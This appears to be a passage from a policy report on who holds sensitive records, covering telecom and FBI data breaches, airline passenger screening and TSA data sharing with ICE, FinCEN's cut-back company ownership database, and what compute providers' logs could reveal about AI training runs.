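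Companies are also easier to sue than agencies. AT&T agreed to pay $28 million to settle customers' claims over the Snowflake theft, or about 25 cents per affected customer. That is probably too little to change how a company of its size protects old records. Agencies don't lose customers or share value after a breach, but inspectors general can audit them and publish the results, as Treasury's has done with FinCEN. Cantwell had no comparable way to examine AT&T.

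### Three causes of exposure

Asking why the phone companies and the FBI held the stolen data is more useful than counting the thefts against either private record-keeping or government databases.

| What was taken | Custodian | Why the data was there |
|---|---|---|
| Call records (Salt Typhoon) | Phone companies | The companies kept them |
| AT&T call records | AT&T, using Snowflake | The company kept them |
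| Wiretap information (Salt Typhoon) | Phone companies | The law required an access route for the government |
| Phone surveillance data | FBI | The agency held its own copy |
| Suspicious activity reports | FinCEN | The agency held its own copy |

Stored data can be stolen no matter who holds it. If AT&T had deleted its 2022 records after a year, the thieves would have found almost none of them. But deletion also keeps records from investigators. The same trade-off applies to encrypted messaging apps, which the FBI and CISA urged Americans to use after Salt Typhoon. If a phone company can't read messages, neither thieves nor the police can get their content from it.

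Building an access route for the government creates a different risk. The FCC's account suggests that the hackers came in through flaws in ordinary equipment, although Cantwell called the wiretap systems "an open door" for Chinese intelligence. Without those systems, the hackers would probably still have got in and stolen call records. The systems added a way to listen to calls and find out whom the government was watching.

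Advocates of private retention can easily overlook this risk of access on demand. Governments can reduce it by asking only for the access they need. A wiretap requires equipment that works in real time, but an employee can look up last month's records on request. The firm still has to protect its list of requests, but a hacker who steals that list doesn't also gain a tool for collecting more data.

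When a company gives an agency a copy of its records, both have to protect them. The FBI's copy covered far fewer people than a phone company's full records, but a thief could assume that nearly everyone in it was of interest to investigators. Limiting what the government receives therefore reduces how many people a theft affects, but it can make each stolen record more revealing. Copies that the government sends to firms are risky too. In 2023, an airline left a copy of the No Fly List on an unsecured server.

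### Who gets breached more often

These cases can't show whether firms or agencies are more likely to lose records, partly because there are far too few of them. If an agency ran a database for 20 years and had one theft, the usual 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate would run from one theft every 790 years to one every 3.6 years. To distinguish reliably between a 1% and a 2% annual risk, researchers would need more than 2,000 years of combined experience from each group, such as 200 firms and 200 agencies observed for over ten years.

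Counting Salt Typhoon's nine victims separately wouldn't solve this, because the same group attacked all of them and they shared many weaknesses. The intrusion at the FBI also came through a private vendor, so it is evidence about the security of both the FBI and the vendor.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Hackers choose targets that hold valuable data, and custodians differ in how hard they look for intruders and how much they reveal. If lawyers told some carriers' staff not to look for Salt Typhoon, the number of known victims may be too low. Agencies can keep breaches of classified systems secret. Any calculation of expected losses therefore has to assume breach rates rather than take them from these cases.

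Old attack rates would be a poor guide now anyway, because AI has made attacks cheaper. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The same day, Patel said that intrusions in the United States were 36% lower under Trump than under his predecessor, but he was counting FBI cases, which depend on how many attacks victims report and agents pursue. The British agency said the attacks were faster and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. They therefore increase the risk for any custodian, public or private, that leaves a known flaw unpatched for seven years.

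## Airline passenger records and the move of watchlist screening to government

To screen airline passengers for terrorists, someone has to compare the airlines' passenger records with the government's secret list of people it considers dangerous, so one side has to give its records to the other. Until 2009, the US government gave its watchlists to the airlines. Now the airlines send the government details of every passenger, and officials have found other uses for this information.

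### What a booking shows

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file that an airline or travel agent creates when someone books a journey. In 2011 the United States and the European Union agreed on 19 types of PNR data that airlines would send to the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The list, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 26 April 2012 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2012), includes names, contact and payment details, itinerary, travel agent, seat, baggage, frequent-flyer information and every change to the booking. It also includes free-text remarks, where a request for a special meal or a wheelchair can reveal someone's religion or health.

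Passport data mainly identifies the traveler by full name, date of birth, gender, citizenship and passport number. A PNR shows how the person arranged the trip, and much of it is whatever the customer or travel agent typed in. PNRs might connect two people who booked separately with the same credit card and sit ten rows apart, which their passport data wouldn't do. But PNRs are worse at establishing identity. When the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens air passengers, asked airlines for names, birth dates and genders, one commenter objected that bookings didn't routinely contain most of this information.

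### From pulling data to pushing it

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress made airlines flying to the United States open their passenger name records (PNRs) to border officials. At first, officials logged in to the airlines' reservation systems and took the data themselves, a method known as "pull". The airlines kept the records but could not review a request before officials saw them, so private retention gave passengers very little protection.

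With the "push" method, the airline selects the agreed data and sends it. The 2011 agreement made push the standard and gave all airlines two years to adopt it. Airlines send each flight's PNRs 96 hours before departure, followed by updates. DHS must delete anything outside the 19 agreed types of data. It can still demand another form of access if an airline has technical problems or there is an urgent threat.

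Push gives airlines control over which fields leave their systems, but DHS still gets a copy of every booking on the flights covered. The agreement therefore limits how DHS stores the data:

| Age of the record | What DHS may keep |
|---|---|
| Up to six months | The full record, in an active database |
| Six months to five years | The record with names, contact details, remarks and passport data masked |
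| Five to 15 years | The masked record, in a dormant database with fewer users |
| Over 15 years | Only data that can no longer identify the passenger |

Officials can unmask a dormant record only for a law enforcement operation tied to an identifiable case, threat or risk. If the case doesn't involve terrorism, they can do so only during the first five of the ten dormant years.

Masking hides data without deleting it. EDRi's *Is the new EU-US PNR Agreement acceptable?*, by a network of European digital rights groups, denies that this is meaningful anonymization. The list of masked fields supports the objection, because payment details and frequent-flyer information are not on it. Someone who knew a passenger's card number might still be able to identify that passenger's trips. A later official review, summarized by the legislative tracking site Parltrack, found that the US Department of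 Homeland Security (DHS) shared passenger name records with other US agencies case by case and logged the sharing. But the reviewers wanted DHS to change how it calculated the six-month period after which records are masked.

### The EU court's limits on passenger records

The EU set up a similar system in 2016. Its passenger name record (PNR) directive requires a national unit in each country to keep passengers' records for five years and mask them after six months. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the law.

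In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union let the directive stand but interpreted it so narrowly that governments had to change how they used it. Its main limits were:

- Governments may use PNRs only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel.
- They may collect PNRs from all flights within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise they must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports.
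- They may not use self-learning software that changes its own screening criteria, and staff must review every match.
- Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body must approve later searches of stored records.
- After six months, they may keep a passenger's record only if there is objective evidence of a link to terrorism or serious crime.

The court was more permissive here than in its rulings on phone records, accepting that governments could collect data on everyone flying into or out of the EU. But it was strict about how the data was handled after a passenger had traveled without arousing suspicion. Human review was clearly needed, because at least five out of six people flagged by automated checks under the directive in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

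The ruling did not change the agreement with the United States. If a passenger flies from Brussels to New York without arousing suspicion, Belgium should therefore delete the passenger's record after six months, while DHS can keep its record for up to 15 years.

### Why airlines lost the job of checking names

US airlines began checking passengers against government lists in the early 1990s. After 2001 they used two parts of the government's terrorist watchlist, the No Fly List of people who may not board and the Selectee List of people who must go through extra screening. TSA generally posted new versions every day on a secure website, and each airline downloaded them and checked its own passengers against them.

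Because airlines did the screening, the government had to give secret lists to dozens of companies. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the attacks, found that the government left some suspects off the airlines' lists because it was reluctant to share intelligence with private firms and foreign countries. In 2004 the Commission recommended that TSA do the matching itself, using the larger set of government watchlists.

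Airlines also matched names inconsistently. Someone on the No Fly List as John Robert Smith might book as Robert Smith or J.R. Smith, and a search for the exact name would miss him. TSA expected airlines to look for similar names but didn't specify which variations to check until April 2008. When auditors interviewed 14 airlines for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2008), some checked more variations than others, and not every airline checked for variations at all.

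Airlines had a practical reason to search less thoroughly. Ten of the 14 airlines told GAO that looking for similar names produced more possible matches, and passengers flagged this way had to show identification at the ticket counter. Thorough searches therefore made lines longer, and careless airlines were unlikely to be caught. Between 2005 and 2007, several people on the No Fly List boarded international flights because airlines had missed them. Border officials found most of these errors by running a second check, which was not done for domestic flights.

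TSA's inspections produced much more favorable results. In fiscal 2007, inspectors found airlines in compliance in 99% of 1,145 watchlist inspections, but only 61 of the inspection records mentioned any test of name matching. As with TD Bank's monitoring software, the regulator could have learned more by running test cases through the system.

False matches were hard to correct. Young children and Senator Edward Kennedy were stopped at airports because they shared names with people on the watchlist, according to American City & County's *Thousands wrongly on terror watch list*. TSA kept a list of people it had cleared but relied on each airline to apply it. Airlines often didn't have a passenger's date of birth until check-in, so they couldn't easily distinguish people with the same name before then.

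### The cancelled CAPPS II plan

TSA had started work on a replacement in March 2003, called CAPPS II after the Computer Assisted Passenger Prescreening System that airlines already ran. Besides comparing names, CAPPS II would have tried to confirm each passenger's identity and then calculated a risk score, as a senior DHS official explained in Government Executive's *Report renews questions about passenger-screening system* (2004).

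GAO told Congress in 2004 that TSA had not fully addressed seven of the eight issues lawmakers had raised, including accuracy, privacy and unauthorized access. The program was also behind schedule, largely because privacy concerns had delayed the passenger data TSA needed from airlines for testing. The airlines' control of the data therefore slowed a program that had not met Congress's conditions. TSA cancelled it that August.

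### How Secure Flight works

TSA replaced CAPPS II with Secure Flight, which Congress required in a 2004 law. Getting the system ready took more than four years and over $200 million, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Delays Continue to Hamper Secure Flight Program*. TSA began taking over watchlist screening from airlines in January 2009 and finished in November 2010.

Passengers must give the airline their full name, date of birth and gender. About 72 hours before departure, the airline sends these to TSA with the itinerary, any passport details it has, and any number that TSA has given the passenger to prevent false matches. TSA's software compares this information with the watchlist, and TSA tells the airline whether to issue a boarding pass, mark the passenger for extra screening or withhold the pass. Analysts review possible matches and may ask the airline to check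 the passenger's identification.

How long TSA keeps the record depends on the result, according to TSA's *Secure Flight Program* (2008):

| Result | How long TSA keeps the record after the trip |
|---|---|
| Cleared automatically | 7 days |
| Possible match | 7 years |
| Confirmed match | 99 years |

The seven-day limit greatly reduces how much a thief could steal, because most passengers' data is deleted soon after they land. Records of possible watchlist matches stay in the database for seven years, even if TSA clears the passenger. TSA says it keeps them because passengers have six years to sue the government and it may need the records as evidence.

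Moving the work to the government did not move most of the cost. TSA's 2008 forecast for the first ten years, in 2005 dollars, was:

| Who bears the cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $1.43 billion | 44% |
| Passengers, in time spent giving details | $0.88 billion | 27% |
| Airlines | $0.63 billion | 19% |
| Travel agents | $0.33 billion | 10% |

Airlines had to reprogram old reservation systems, and their staff had to spend an estimated 25 more seconds on each phone booking. The airlines also saved money by no longer checking the watchlists, but TSA couldn't estimate how much.

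### Errors after the move

Secure Flight gave every airline the same matching standard, but it still made mistakes. At GAO's request, TSA compiled a list of passengers whom the system had failed to match to two high-risk lists between November 2010 and July 2013. According to GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014), TSA had no timely and reliable record of all the known cases, and no process for finding out why checkpoint staff sometimes failed to follow the system's instructions. GAO reported that DHS later set up a way to document matching errors.

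The public version of the audit omits sensitive details about how well the system identifies people, so outsiders can't tell how much better TSA is at matching than the airlines were. Some weaknesses exist regardless of who does the matching. In 2009, GAO warned that someone on the list could book under a false name and show a forged driver's license in that name.

In 2010, after a man tried to blow up a flight to the United States, TSA expanded the program by using risk-based rules to pick out passengers who weren't necessarily on any watchlist. It later started scoring passengers on their travel data, as part of a program launched in 2011 that gives low-risk passengers quicker screening. Once TSA was receiving everyone's data, it brought back some of the risk scoring that had been among the most contentious parts of CAPPS II.

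### A watchlist on an airline's open server

In January 2023, a Swiss hacker known as maia arson crimew found a copy of the No Fly List on an unsecured server belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline that flies for United. The Daily Dot reported that the file had more than 1.5 million entries, though many were aliases of the same people. CommuteAir said the file was a 2019 version of the list and the server was for testing.

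This was a leak of government data from a private firm. It could warn suspects that the government was watching them and expose people listed by mistake. Airlines also still had copies of the list after Secure Flight, since the leaked version dates from more than eight years after TSA finished taking over the matching.

Giving every firm a copy of the same list is much riskier than leaving each firm with its own customers' records, because a leak at any one firm would expose the whole list. In fiscal 2007, TSA's watchlist rules applied to 72 US airlines. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁷², or about 51%.

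### The airlines' clearing house sells ticket data

The Airlines Reporting Corporation (ARC) processes payments between travel agencies and airlines. Its owners include American, Delta, United and several foreign airlines. In 2025, journalists revealed that ARC had been selling US government agencies access to a searchable database of tickets. The data included names, full itineraries and financial details, and ARC told the government agencies not to mention where they got it, according to 404 Media's *Airlines Don't Want You to Know They Sold Your Flight Data*.

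404 Media's *Airlines Sell 5 Billion Plane Ticket Records to the Government* reported that the database held five billion ticketing records from more than 270 airlines and 12,800 travel agencies. Its users, including the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), could search it without a warrant. Some federal contracts were years old; Truthdig's *The Airline Industry Is Selling Your Data to ICE* reported that the Defense Department signed one in 2017.

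Like the private organization that the President's Review Group suggested might hold phone records, ARC keeps many companies' data in one place outside government. But a private custodian protects customers only if it has a reason to resist government requests, and ARC was earning money by selling access. An agency that buys data doesn't need a judge's approval or a subpoena that the custodian could contest. ARC's request for secrecy also made travelers less likely to learn that their records had been searched.

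Public pressure worked fairly quickly once the sales of ticket data became known. Members of Congress wrote to urge the airlines to stop, and revealed that the Internal Revenue Service had used the data without a warrant. In November 2025, Airlines Reporting Corp. (ARC) replied that the program "is sunsetting this year", according to *Airlines Reporting Corp. says it's ending sales of ticket data to police* (2025), from Papers, Please!, a website that campaigns for travelers' rights.

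### Screening data used for deportations

TSA began sharing Secure Flight data with ICE for immigration enforcement in March 2025, according to a lawsuit by the watchdog group American Oversight (2026). The two agencies, both part of DHS, signed an agreement in May, and the *New York Times* reported on the program in December. Marcus wrote in *The TSA is providing airline passenger data to ICE* that TSA was sending passengers' details several times a week. ICE compared the names with its list of people under deportation orders and sent agents to the airport.

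By February 2026, TSA had given ICE records on more than 31,000 travelers, and its tips had led to more than 800 arrests, according to Reuters' *ICE Arrested More Than 800 People After Tips From TSA, Investigation Shows*. That is about one arrest for every 39 travelers. A former ICE official said that about three-quarters of flagged names in one region led to arrests, according to Newser's *TSA Provides Passenger Lists to Accelerate Deportations*. The two rates may measure different things, since ICE may not have tried to arrest everyone whose record it received.

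Some commenters on the 2008 rule worried that Secure Flight could become a law enforcement tool. TSA replied that it had "strictly limited the function of Secure Flight" to watchlist matching, but in the same document it reserved the right to share data for "national security, law enforcement, immigration, or intelligence purposes". TSA now cites that rule as its authority for helping ICE, according to Government Executive (2026).

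The seven-day retention limit did little to prevent the new use. It stops officials from looking up where most people flew last year, but ICE wanted to know where people would be in the next few days, which TSA learns before they fly. A retention limit therefore also needs rules on how the records may be used, preferably in a law that the agency can't reinterpret on its own.

Airlines had already sent the data to TSA for another purpose, so no company was in a position to refuse ICE. Travelers also can't easily check whether ICE received their records. *When you fly, you fly with ICE* (Papers, Please!, 2026) points out that TSA has exempted Secure Flight from the part of the Privacy Act that would normally let people find out who has received their records.

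DHS defended the program as a way to stop people who are in the country illegally from flying freely. Ha Nguyen McNeill, then TSA's acting head, told a House committee that her agency did not send ICE the information but helped it "check against information". She would not give details of what TSA shared. Under the PNR agreement, DHS may share European bookings with other US agencies only to support particular cases, and the EU can suspend the agreement if a dispute over it isn't resolved. No outside party has similar power over the data TSA collects on domestic passengers, so those passengers have to rely on Congress and the courts.

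## Company ownership records: a US central database built and then cut back

After the US government began receiving data on every air passenger, officials found new uses for it, but the government cut back its database of company owners. FinCEN opened the database in January 2024, exempted nearly every company from filing in March 2025, and announced in August 2026 that it would delete most of the data it had collected. Banks still have to ask their corporate customers who owns them.

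### What banks could find out

American companies are formed under state or tribal law, and most states don't ask companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Many states collect the names of officers or managers, but GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) notes that these people may not be the owners. A shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business, can therefore hold money without revealing whose it is.

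Before 2024, the federal government relied on banks to ask corporate customers who owned them, under a 2016 FinCEN rule. Banks had to check the identities of the owners a customer named, but they could normally take the customer's word that these were the real owners. If a fraudster put his cousin's name on the form, the bank would check the cousin's genuine driver's license and open the account.

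The rule also did not cover companies without an account at an American bank. If a company had one, an investigator had to work out which bank it used before she could subpoena the ownership records. Finding every company that one suspect owned was even harder, because the records were scattered across thousands of banks.

Congress tried to close these gaps with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on January 1, 2021. It required companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN, so investigators would have one place to search and companies without bank accounts would also have to file. FinCEN still depended on companies to tell the truth, but the Act made it a crime to willfully lie or fail to report. Offenders faced up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, and a civil penalty of up to $500 a day.

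### The database as Congress designed it

FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file. The Act exempted 23 kinds of organization, largely because regulators already supervised them or they reported similar information elsewhere. Other companies had to give each owner's name, date of birth, address, and the number of an identity document such as a passport. An owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or had "substantial control" over it.

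The database was never meant to be public. Who could search it, and on what terms, depended on the user:

| User | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Federal security, intelligence and law enforcement agencies | A signed agreement with FinCEN and a reason for each search |
| State, local and tribal police | An agreement, plus a court's authorization |
| Foreign authorities | A request through a US federal agency |
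| Banks | The company's consent |

These rules were stricter than those for FinCEN's older database of bank reports, which local police can search without court approval. The head of each agency also had to certify that the agency protected the data properly. From May 2025, FinCEN checked a sample of searches every month for warning signs, such as searches that didn't match the stated reason. According to GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026), FinCEN had found no problems by March 2026. This is only weak evidence that the controls worked, because agencies were making few searches by then.

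Most of the cost fell on the companies. FinCEN's estimates, as the trade publication PPC Land reported them, put a price on the time companies would spend:

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | $21.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Updates | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total | $22.7 billion | $5.6 billion |

FinCEN estimated that a company with a simple structure would need about 90 minutes for its first report, at a cost of roughly $82. A complex company might need almost 11 hours and spend $2,600. The total cost was large mainly because so many companies had to file.

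### Half the reports and few searches

The database held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, half the number of companies FinCEN had expected to file. Probably fewer than half of those companies had filed, since some of the reports may have been updates. Foreign companies had filed only about 15,000 of the reports.

FinCEN first gave access to six federal agencies, including the FBI and the Secret Service. Their searches increased from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and generally stayed low. FinCEN blamed the decline on lawsuits, changes to the program and the 2025 exemption. But the first nationwide court order against the Act came in December 2024, so it can't explain the October drop.

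Agencies then started to leave. The Postal Inspection Service and the IRS's criminal investigators gave up their access in mid-2025, and the FBI let its agreement expire in February 2026. Another 22 agencies had been waiting to join, but by the end of March FinCEN had completed an agreement with only one office, which was part of the Treasury. FinCEN had not yet opened the database to state police or banks.

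Investigators had less reason to look up a company when there was a good chance it had never filed, so the low number of searches is weak evidence of how useful a complete database would have been. The IRS and the Postal Inspection Service told FinCEN they might come back, depending on the final rule.

### How the government reversed course

Small-business groups challenged the Act in several courts. On December 3, 2024, four weeks before the main filing deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule on January 7, 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the first order later that month. The second judge lifted his in February, which removed the last barrier to general enforcement, according to Business Law Today's *The Corporate Transparency Act*. FinCEN set a new deadline of March 21.

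By then Donald Trump was president, and his administration had ordered agencies to reduce the cost of complying with regulations. On March 2, the Treasury said it would not enforce the reporting duty against US citizens or domestic companies. FinCEN exempted them on March 26 through an interim rule that took effect before the public could comment. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report. There were about 20,000 of them, or 0.06% of the number of companies originally required to report.

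Meanwhile, a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the Act in December 2025, rejecting the claim that it violated the Fourth Amendment. The ruling suggests that, unlike New York's demand for every Airbnb booking, a reporting requirement can satisfy the Fourth Amendment even if it covers tens of millions of companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing, at least if they report little more than names and identifying details. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reported.

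FinCEN had already made the exemption permanent in a final rule issued on August 11, 2026. No US company has to file, whatever its size or ownership, as Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz explain in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Foreign companies have to report only their foreign owners.

A later rule could reverse the "permanent" exemption. States that opposed the Act had urged the Supreme Court to take the case because the law "could spring back to life with a change in the administration", according to Thomson Reuters. On October 27, 20 other states and the District of Columbia sued to revive it. They argue that the government can't repeal a law by regulation, and that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies covered amounts to repeal.

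### Deleting the reports

FinCEN also said it would delete, in one operation, information about US companies and about anyone it reasonably believes is a US person, for instance because they gave a US passport number. Data on Americans in reports filed after February 10, 2027 will stay in the database. FinCEN won't tell individual owners when it has deleted their data, but it will post a notice on its website when it has finished, according to McDermott's *FinCEN narrows beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* (2026).

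The law firm Sidley wrote in *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* that it was still unclear in late October whether FinCEN had begun the deletion. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion while it hears their case.

Critics have a strong argument that FinCEN has no authority to delete the ownership information companies filed. The Act requires FinCEN to keep a company's information for at least five years after the company ceases to exist. In *Shall Be Maintained*, the lawyer David Lopez-Kurtz points out that the Treasury's power to exempt companies from filing is different from a power to exempt itself from keeping what they filed. FinCEN justified the deletion by citing privacy, information security and public trust, but named no law that allows it. The Treasury could point to its general power to grant exemptions from the Bank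 Secrecy Act's requirements, including the requirement to keep these records. Lopez-Kurtz replies that such a power would let the Treasury excuse itself from almost any order Congress gave it under that law. He also notes that two bills in Congress would order the deletion, which would be unnecessary if FinCEN already had the authority.

FinCEN has a valid security reason for deleting the reports. They contain birth dates, addresses and passport numbers for millions of people, and if no agency needs them, keeping them risks theft for no benefit.

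A later administration could restore the filing duty, but many companies would have to repeat the work because it couldn't recover their deleted reports. FinCEN estimated that companies had incurred about $9 billion in costs by the end of 2024, or about 40% of the expected first-year total.

### The burden on owners and the risk from shell companies

The Treasury's main argument is that the reports burdened "millions of law-abiding business owners", as Treasury secretary Scott Bessent put it in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN puts the savings at about $9 billion a year, which is close to the original rule's average annual cost over five years. That average includes the expensive first year, and companies had already paid much of that year's cost. The table above implies savings of about $5.6 billion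 in a normal later year, which is still a lot of money for a database that few people searched.

FinCEN also argues that foreign companies are riskier. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, which found that most of the shell company cases it analyzed involved a company in a foreign jurisdiction. But many of those cases could have involved American companies too. The exemption also depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it, so a foreign criminal who sets up a company in Delaware doesn't have to report who owns it, but one who registers a foreign company there does.

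The Treasury's own 2026 assessment of money laundering risks supports the other side. It described several cases in which shell companies helped launder the proceeds of drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. GAO concluded that the exemption may perpetuate these risks and recommended in May 2026 that the Treasury identify ways to address them. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

These cases show that criminals use shell companies, but not that the database would have exposed them. A launderer could have lied on the form or not filed at all, and honest owners were more likely to comply. A false report can still help investigators by giving them the name of someone to question and a crime to charge. Neither side has published evidence on how many investigations the database helped, so it is impossible to say whether the database was worth $5.6 billion a year.

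### What banks must still collect

The final rule did not change banks' duty to identify the owners of corporate customers. FinCEN called this duty an important control against money laundering and cited it when arguing that the government didn't need reports from domestic companies. That argument is odd because Congress created the database partly to fill gaps in the banks' records. A shell company that never opens an American account still doesn't have to tell anyone who owns it.

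FinCEN has also relaxed the banks' duty. Until February 2026, a bank had to identify and verify a company's owners every time the company opened an account. Now the bank must do so only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own assessment of the customer's risk calls for it. For example, a bank doesn't have to ask about a longtime customer's owners again just because the customer opens a savings account. The change reduces repeated paperwork, but a bank may take longer to learn that a low-risk customer has been sold.

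More changes are likely because the Act required FinCEN to revise the bank rule to fit the new database, and FinCEN had not started by June 2026. Congress had expected the database to support the banks' checks, but those checks now substitute for the missing database.

In this case, private record-keeping duties lasted longer than the central database, which one administration cut back by regulation. But the bank rule is also a FinCEN regulation, and a single order loosened it, so a change of policy can weaken private record-keeping too. Some central databases do last, such as the government's collection of bank reports, which is more than 50 years old. The ownership database was especially vulnerable because it was new, few agencies depended on it, and millions of business owners had a reason to want it gone. The small-business lobby NFIB and dozens of members of Congress had pressed FinCEN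 to destroy the data.

The banks' records also give investigators a partial backup. After the sweep, a bank will still have the ownership details it collected when a company opened its account.

### Ownership registers in Europe

European countries also have central registers of company owners, and the most important court case about them concerned public access. A 2018 EU law required governments to open the registers to the public. In November 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement because it seriously interfered with owners' privacy and went further than strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Some countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, quickly closed their registers to the public.

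After the ruling, governments could still collect the information, and authorities and banks could still use it. A 2024 EU law gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering. Outsiders can find things that officials miss, as Howard Wilkinson did at Danske Bank by checking Britain's public company register.

European registers are also harder for a single government to abandon, because EU law requires every member state to have one. The law behind the American database let the Treasury secretary exempt whole classes of companies if two other cabinet members agreed. International pressure has so far not changed the US position. Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, said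 the United States should make accurate and current ownership information available. FinCEN issued its final rule less than two months later.

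## Compute records: what they contain and who would keep them

Compute providers already hold most of the records a government would want about AI training, but not the customer's code and data, which providers normally promise not to inspect.

### What a provider already knows

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers collect from their privacy policies and from conversations with large and small companies:

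| Record | Examples | What it helps to show | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours reserved | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | The kind of job and its rough size | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
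| Chip | How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Content | Code, training data, settings | What the customer is making | Providers don't normally see it |

Identity details are the least reliable of these records. A customer can give a false name or connect through another country, but it can't make the bill understate how many chips it rented.

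The provider also knows which machines in a cluster its network connects, and machines can work on the same training run only if they can exchange data. It meters the data going in and out, which can reveal whether machines elsewhere are taking part.

### From chip-hours to operations

Suppose a customer reserves 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If utilization is 34%, the total is:

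10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million × 40,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is just above 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching the threshold in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at the same utilization. By this formula, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and 38,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. Heim and colleagues may have assumed a slower version of the chip.

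The estimate is weakest on utilization, which doesn't appear on the bill. The customer in the example would have used 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilization and about 1.6 × 10²⁶ at 50%, so customers with the same bill could fall on either side of the threshold. A provider can narrow the range with the chips' built-in counters, which record how many instructions the chips execute. Power draw also helps, though it isn't proportional to the work done.

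Even an exact total would not show how large a model the customer trained. Developers try out many designs before the final run, and Egan and Heim think the whole process may take two to four times as much compute as that run. A customer that used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore have trained a model with only 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It might instead have trained ten small models or no models at all.

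### What the records leave out

Providers can partly tell these cases apart. In 2024, a large training run kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, sent data between them in regular patterns and exchanged little with the outside internet. A chatbot serving the public, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users.

Researchers trained software to recognize AI jobs from measurements like these, and it distinguished ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that this would be harder in a commercial data center, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even at 95% accuracy, the software would misclassify 50 of every 1,000 jobs, which is a high error rate for reports to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a training run, for example by using a less efficient method. That could waste millions of dollars on a large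 run, which would deter some developers but perhaps not a government.

No measurement of power or traffic shows what data a model learned from, whether it passed a safety test or what it can do. Biden's order had a separate reporting rule for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and a provider could not have checked whether the rule covered a customer. Newer chips have secure areas that might eventually let a customer prove a single fact of this kind without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

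### Know-your-customer checks for chips

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that compute providers should check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. The checks would apply above a threshold, which would initially be about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. A provider would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for, and keep a record of what it supplied or refused. Since a customer might reach the threshold gradually, the provider would set warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of it, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks.

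The government would receive reports only on customers who matched a "high-risk" profile it had defined. The profile might include companies on the US export blacklist, companies with unclear funding, companies sending large amounts of data to a country of concern, and anyone who asked for far more compute than today's leading models need. The last criterion is closer to a currency transaction report than to a suspicious activity report, because it would flag an honest company simply for being ahead of its rivals.

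Egan and Heim hoped that FinCEN's ownership database would make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies, but American companies no longer have to file with it, so a provider would usually have to trust customers to name their real owners, as banks do. They also suggested that government investigators could make spot checks. These now look more necessary, and they would be manageable because there are so few customers of this size.

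The 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues gives providers four roles: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records of computing use, verifying what customers say about themselves and, in some cases, enforcing the rules by cutting off access. Providers would answer official demands and report very large training runs. They might also send regulators reports of suspected violations and anonymous totals for following trends in AI.

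The provider would check a developer's description of its work against the logs. A developer might say, for example, that it was training several small models, none large enough to report. If the logs recorded 40,000 chips working on one job for three months, the provider would pass the case to the regulator. It would have firmer grounds for a report than a bank usually has, because a bank has to guess at a customer's purpose.

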